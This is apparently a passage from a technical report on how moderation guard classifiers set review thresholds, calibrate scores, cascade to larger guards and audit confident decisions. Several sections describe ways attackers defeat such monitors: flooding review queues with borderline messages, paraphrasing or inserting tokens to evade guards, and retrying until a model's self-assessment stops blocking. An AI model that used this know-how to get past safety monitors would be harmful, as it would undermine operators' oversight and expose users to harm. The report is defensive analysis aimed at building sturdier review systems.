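An attacker who can't get harmful messages past the classifier might try to overload the reviewers. In the first section's example, the well-spread classifier sends reviewers 2,000 messages a day, the most they can review, and 520 of those are harmful. If someone adds 2,000 harmless messages a day that score between 0.10 and 0.90, total traffic rises by only 2%, but the queue doubles. Reviewers who take messages in random order would then find about 260 of the 520 harmful ones.

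If the service let the other 2,000 through, the number of missed harmful messages would rise from 100 to 360. If it held them back, it would delay 1,740 harmless messages, and the backlog would grow by another 2,000 each day the flood continued.

The saturated classifier is less exposed at first. It sends reviewers only 400 messages a day, so they could handle 1,600 more before any harmful message had to wait. But the methods for restoring a middle band also make it easier to fill. Temperature scaling widens the range of log-odds that a fixed band covers. If an operator reviews every disagreement among five guards, an attacker needs to cause an error in only one of them to create a review case.

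Obadinma and colleagues warn that attacks that lower confidence could overload expert reviewers and slow decisions down. Their image experiments also suggest that lowering confidence is easier than raising it. For photographs that a network classified with about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by at least 10 points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by about as much took 36.5. They did not test a review queue, and a person flooding a moderation service wouldn't need to alter existing messages, since they could send any harmless messages that receive doubtful scores.

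### Conformal guarantees under attack

Ordinary conformal prediction fails under attack. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that changes to an input that are too small to see can drastically reduce how often the prediction set contains the true label. Gendler and colleagues proposed a robust version in 2022. Yan, Romano and Weng explain and correct that version in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024).

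The method assumes that an attacker starts with an ordinary case x and can change it only to some x̃ within a distance ε. It uses a score S(x, y) that is high when label y fits the case badly, and normally keeps every label whose score is at most a threshold τ. To limit the attacker's influence, it adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and averages their scores. After a further transformation, a change of size ε can raise this smoothed score by at most ε/σ. Raising the threshold by the same amount restores the guarantee:

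$$\tau_{\text{adj}} = \tau + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

If the true label was in the set for the original case, it is then also in the set for the altered one.

Protecting against evasion makes the label sets larger, so more messages keep both labels and go to review. In the earlier example, the guard's log-odds average 12 for harmful messages and −12 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose the operator wants to miss at most 1% of harmful messages even if attackers can lower the log-odds by some fixed amount.

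| Largest reduction in log-odds | Allow below | Harmless messages allowed | Harmless messages reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.6 | 75% | 24% |
| 5 | −11.6 | 52% | 47% |
| 10 | −16.6 | 28% | 71% |
| 20 | −26.6 | 3% | 96% |

Yan and colleagues show that the amount of extra caution depends on how many calibration scores lie just beyond the old threshold. In a saturated guard, many scores can fall in that small range, so moving the threshold even slightly may send a large share of traffic to review.

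They also found a gap in the original guarantee. It requires the exact average over all possible noise, but in practice a computer averages a limited number of copies. Their correction adds a margin for this error:

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \beta}{2N}}$$

where N is the number of copies and β the accepted chance that the margin is too small. With 2,000 copies and β = 0.001, the margin is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is wider than the whole range from 0.97 to 1 in which a saturated guard may place most of its flags. In their image tests, the corrected method often kept every possible label. Transforming the scores and retraining the classifier made the sets up to 17 times smaller on ImageNet.

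Running a guard 2,000 times per message would take 200 million runs a day for the example service. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a check that approves or rejects each prediction with fewer runs. On ImageNet, the check needed one run instead of 1,950, although choosing the label still took 50. The check approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full method. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it limits the average share of cases in which the check approves a prediction that an attacker has changed, but doesn't protect each individual case.

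Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead calibrate on cases that they have altered with their own attacks. When they calibrated with a suitable attack strength, the error rate stayed near its target across a range of attack strengths in later tests. An operator would still have to guess roughly how strong real attacks will be.

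Researchers have also derived worst-case limits for calibration. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) bounds the Brier score and approximates a bound on ECE. *CalCErt* (2026) gives limits for each confidence bin in medical image classification. Both papers again assume that an attacker can make only small changes.

That assumption doesn't fit free text well. A small change to an image's pixels usually leaves its meaning intact, but adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing nearly every word. In the tests described earlier, paraphrases often changed the larger Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts, and *Guarding the Meaning* found even greater inconsistency in smaller guards.

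For text, the limit can be the number of tokens an attacker may insert or delete. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the defender then has to consider the ways to reverse those changes. If an attacker may have inserted five tokens into a message that now has 105, there are about 97 million ways to choose which five to remove. Smoothing avoids checking them all, but the guarantee still covers only five insertions, and an attacker can rewrite the whole message.

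The method also works only if there is an original, unaltered input. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' version, only that input has to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. This makes sense if an attacker tampers with an ordinary photograph. But a person who writes a harmful message specifically to evade a guard may never have written an ordinary version of it, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

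## How can review tiers be built around imperfect scores?

Operators who can't make a guard's scores fully reliable still have to decide which messages people will check. They can set score thresholds at fixed probabilities, match them to the number of cases reviewers can handle, or weigh the harm from misses and wrongful blocks against the effort of review. None of these methods can catch the errors that a guard makes with full confidence, so operators also need other signals and random audits.

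### Fixed probabilities and fixed workloads

A rule such as "review everything from 0.10 to 0.90" is easy to explain and treats the same score the same way every day. But the length of the review queue changes with the traffic. If the number of harmful messages in the first section's example doubled and their scores kept the same spread, the well-spread classifier would send reviewers 2,520 messages a day, but they can check only 2,000.

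An operator can also tune fixed thresholds on labelled cases to meet an error limit. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) did this for contract clauses. The system automated as many decisions as it could while keeping the error rate among them at or below 2%, and 96% to 98% of clauses needed no review. But only about 0.6% of the clauses were positive, so a system that called every clause negative would also have met the limit. Moderation traffic is just as imbalanced, so an operator who cares about missed harm has to set a separate limit for it.

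A capacity rule sends reviewers only as many messages as they can check, such as the 2,000 that rank highest each day. Ranking by unsafe score works even when the scores are badly calibrated. However, the threshold moves without anyone deciding to move it. If the number of harmful messages doubles, reviewers still check 2,000 and more harmful messages go out. If the guard's scores are saturated, thousands of messages may also tie at the cutoff, and reviewers then see a random selection of them.

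### Thresholds from costs

The earlier cost rule chose only between allowing and blocking. A review is a third choice, with a cost of C_review. If reviewers make no mistakes, it is the cheapest choice when C_review is lower than both C_miss × p, the expected cost of allowing the message, and C_block × (1 − p), the expected cost of blocking it. This gives the band

$$\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{block}}}$$

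Suppose a miss costs $10, a wrongful block $5 and a review $0.50. The review band runs from 0.05 to 0.90. If a review cost more than $3.33, the lower limit would exceed the upper one and no message would be worth reviewing.

The table applies these costs to the two classifiers from the first section.

| Rule | Well-spread classifier, daily cost | Saturated classifier, daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| No review, block from 0.50 | $4,100 | $4,100 |
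| Review 0.10 to 0.90 | $2,100 | $3,625 |
| Review 0.05 to 0.90 | $2,000 | $3,575 |
| Review 0.01 to 0.99 | $2,550 | $3,450 |
| Review everything from 0.01 up | $2,600 | $3,325 |

The formula picks the cheapest rule for the well-spread classifier, whose scores are calibrated, but not for the saturated one. Automatic blocking is cheaper than human review only when more than 90% of the messages are harmful. Of the messages that the saturated classifier scores above 0.99, only 86% are harmful, so it would be cheaper to have people check those too. Recalibrating the scores would show this, and reviewing the messages would save $250 a day. Most of the remaining cost comes from the 250 harmful messages at the bottom of the scale, which account for $2,500. Reviewing the messages there would cost more than it would save, because so few are harmful.

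Uniform overconfidence narrows the review band by a predictable amount. Suppose a guard needs a temperature of 6, about what Qwen2.5-32B needed in Safety-Flag, and the operator applies the band from 0.05 to 0.90 to its raw scores. Reviewers then see only messages whose true probability of harm is between 0.38 and 0.59. Allowing a message just below the band has an expected cost of $3.80, while reviewing it would cost $0.50.

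An operator can use both costs and reviewer capacity to decide which messages to review. The operator sorts messages by the expected cost of an automatic decision, as Yadav recommends, and works down the list until the reviewers run out of time or that cost falls below the cost of a review. The last few cases also show whether another reviewer would save more than they cost. With the well-spread classifier and a band from 0.10 to 0.90, reviewing the next 1,000 messages would cost $500 and save $600.

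### Diminishing returns

Reviewers find fewer errors as they move away from the most doubtful cases. The next table shows how many wrong automatic decisions they would correct per 100 messages in each range, compared with a single cutoff at 0.5.

| Score | Well-spread | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 15 | 17 |
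| 0.50 to 0.90 | 30 | 35 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 7 | 30 |
| above 0.99 | 0 | 14 |

Muric and Minton simulated the effect of human review on sets of 10,000 cases, half with scores around 0.88 and half around 0.12. They tried 900 pairs of thresholds and repeated each simulation 100 times. With no review, these scores imply an F1 of about 0.88. Reviewing the best-chosen 20% of cases raised it to about 0.93, and each additional share reviewed added less. Precision rose quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while recall rose more slowly.

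The method was also applied to a real system that matches database records, where it forecast an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of cases in review. But those records were unlabelled, so the forecast is reliable only if the system's scores are calibrated. An operator who uses this method to decide how many reviewers to hire should first check calibration on labelled traffic.

The best review band also depends on the operator's goal. For calibrated scores, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. An operator whose best F1 is 0.80 would therefore maximise it by cutting at 0.40, and the most useful reviews would shift away from 0.5. Reviewer mistakes also limit which messages are worth reviewing, a problem Muric and Minton leave for later work. If reviewers are wrong on 5% of cases, sending them messages with a true probability of harm below 0.05 adds more errors than it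 removes.

### Learning when to escalate

An operator can combine several weak signals into one better ranking. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple linear model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is correct. Like CorrectGuard, it assesses another model's verdicts, but it uses signals from that model's output instead of the text of the message. The signals include the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and two answers that the language model can give instead of yes or no. One means that the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a video has no transcript, and the other means that the policy doesn't settle the case.

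Bachar and colleagues also propose acting on the special answers by sending cases with too little evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to update the guidelines.

The GPT-4o-mini test set from OpenAI's moderation dataset contained about 900 verdicts, 150 of them wrong. The published F1 scores imply the results below. The last column counts a missed error as 1 and a review as 0.64, the ratio Bachar and colleagues used.

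| Signal | Verdicts reviewed | Errors caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Gap between the two likeliest answers | 331 | 117 | 245 |
| Trained combination | 148 | 105 | 140 |

The trained combination caught nearly as many errors as the gap alone, with less than half the reviews. At this cost ratio, reviews are worthwhile only if at least 64% of the selected verdicts are wrong. The share was 71% for the combination and 35% for the gap alone.

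The paper reports a much larger saving, from $132 to $38, because its cost formula double-counts errors by charging for each missed one and also giving a credit for each caught one. The number of reviews is a more reliable measure of the improvement.

On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, reviews fell from 107 to 80 and AUROC rose from 84% to 89% for GPT-4o-mini, but AUROC fell from 75% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Bachar and colleagues found that written reasoning inflated confidence and worsened calibration, so they left it out of the reported results. They did not test specialised guards such as Llama Guard, whose more saturated probabilities might contribute less to the combination.

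### Sending doubtful cases to a larger guard

A larger guard model can handle some of the cases that would otherwise go to human reviewers. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) tests cascades in which a small guard decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger, more expensive guard. Across 18 guards from four families and 10 benchmarks, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 6% to 28%. Recalibration with temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression brought it below 2.5% in most cases.

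A cascade from a guard with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cost 55% less to run. If cost is proportional to size, running the small guard on every message costs 25% as much as running the larger one. The remaining 20% would cover passing about one message in five to the larger guard. The small guard therefore produced a usable middle band of scores on these benchmarks. On ordinary traffic where 1% of messages are harmful, the share passed on would probably be much smaller.

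OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a similar arrangement that the company uses internally, in which small, fast classifiers choose which content a slower reasoning model will assess. In both systems, as in Majhi and colleagues' pipeline, harmful messages that the small model confidently passes never reach the larger one.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

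Anthropic gets a further signal from Claude's own assessment of each conversation, as described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how high a priority the case should have for human review, with a one-sentence explanation. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a few more tokens.

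At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement with another model, so harm that neither model flags doesn't count as a miss.

A 1% false-positive rate still creates a lot of review work when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations produce about 78 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by customer each night and passes accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, a Chinese news report on the system (凤凰网, 2026).

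Grouping flags by account creates useful tiers even when each flag is only a yes or no. Suppose an account has 20 harmless conversations in a day, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%, while an account with 10 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three. But false flags are rarely independent. For example, a toxicologist may ask about poisons all day. Grouping also misses someone who needs only one harmful answer.

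O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation may have just been manipulated by an attacker in it. A separate guard is at least isolated from that manipulation. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, which supports using it alongside a separate guard. It seems weaker as an immediate filter. 凤凰网 reports that blocking on its flags reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which attempts failed and try again.

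### Precision on live uploads

In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects previously unidentified child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. The card has separate sections on precision in live traffic and on integrating the classifier into a wider system. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) say the card gives substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, and that organisations need this detail to choose thresholds and decide when to involve people.

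Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The classifier's flags were also about twice as likely to be right. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1.9.

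At one partner company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Some of the remaining images may have broken other rules, but a 72% confirmation rate is a weak basis for automatically banning or reporting someone. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) notes that the score is meant to guide human reviewers. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged content and report it.

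Average precision and recall can hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. A review band can't correct this gap if the missed images score below it.

### Random audits of confident decisions

Reviewers who see only the middle band of scores learn nothing about errors outside it. Appeals reveal some wrongful blocks, and user reports reveal some missed harm, but both depend on someone noticing and complaining, and two people planning a crime together won't report each other. A second guard model finds only what it can detect. Random sampling avoids these biases because every message has a known chance of selection, whatever its score, so it is the only way to get an unbiased estimate of confident errors without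 labelling everything.

If a share m of the automatically allowed messages is harmful, an audit of n messages finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detecting a rate of 0.1%, the operator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.001)} \approx 2{,}995$$

Measuring the rate takes far more work than detecting it.

| Aim, if 0.1% of allowed messages are harmful | Messages to audit | Days for ten reviewers |
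|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 2,995 | 1.5 |
| 99% chance of finding at least one | 4,603 | 2.3 |
| Estimate the rate to within half its value | about 15,400 | 8 |
| Estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value | about 96,000 | 48 |

If an audit of 2,995 allowed messages finds no harm, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of allowed messages are harmful. This does not mean that the guard misses fewer than 0.1% of harmful messages. If 1% of traffic is harmful and the guard misses 0.1% of that, only one message in 100,000 is a miss. A 95% chance of finding a miss would take about 300,000 audited messages, or 150 days of the whole team's time.

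A saturated guard leaves reviewers with spare time, which they can use for audits. In the first section's example, they could audit a random 1,600 of the lowest-scoring messages each day. They would find about four harmful messages, compared with the 0.16 expected from the scores, so a single day of audits would probably expose the miscalibration. If they also audited 100 messages scored above 0.99, they would find about 14 that were wrongly blocked.

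An operator can audit suspicious groups more often and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as every message has some chance of selection. To get that estimate, the operator counts each harmful message found as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a second guard disputes 2,000 of the 98,350 verdicts, and 150 of the 250 missed messages are among them. An operator who split 1,000 audits evenly between disputed and undisputed verdicts would find about 38 harmful messages, compared with 2.5 in a simple random sample of the same size. But the standard error of the estimated total would fall only from 157 to 140, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 96,350 verdicts that the second guard did not dispute.

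Reviewer errors matter more when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless message in 1,000 harmful, an audit of the messages the guard passed will suggest that about 0.1% are harmful, even when the guard has missed nothing. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

Audits also require a record of what the system allowed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that turned off both blocking and the logging of flags, so flagged traffic never reached review. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the period and found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, 757 of them from its own teams. It could do this because the raw transcripts still existed. Such a search doesn't replace a random human audit, since it could find only what Claude recognised as harmful.

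### Likelihood and severity

A score measures likelihood, not severity, so developers can easily misread it. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks whether a sexual-content score of 50% means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. That score could mean either. A review priority can also reflect likelihood. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, Google's Content Safety API gives images and videos a higher review priority the more likely they are to be abusive.

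The cost formula needs both quantities. Suppose a missed insult costs $1 and a missed bomb threat costs $1,000.

| Message | Probability of violation | Cost if missed | Expected cost of allowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.95 | $1 | $0.95 |
| Possible bomb threat | 0.10 | $1,000 | $100 |

A queue sorted by probability puts the insult ahead of the possible threat, although ignoring the threat would cost about 100 times as much. If each review costs $0.50, the lower threshold would be 0.50 for insults and 0.0005 for bomb threats. An operator therefore needs separate thresholds for different kinds of harm, and a severity label from the guard or another model. OpenAI's model card lists signals for severe subcategories that are separate from the main CSAM signal.

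A threshold of 0.0005 is hard to use with a saturated guard because most of the guard's scores cluster near that value. Unless the log-odds still rank messages in that range, the operator must either review a huge share of the traffic or accept some severe misses.

Severity also matters when there is little doubt. A bomb threat scored at 0.999 needs no review to decide whether to block it, but someone may have to call the police. A queue of only uncertain cases would leave it out, so the operator needs an urgent tier for severe cases, however confident the guard is.
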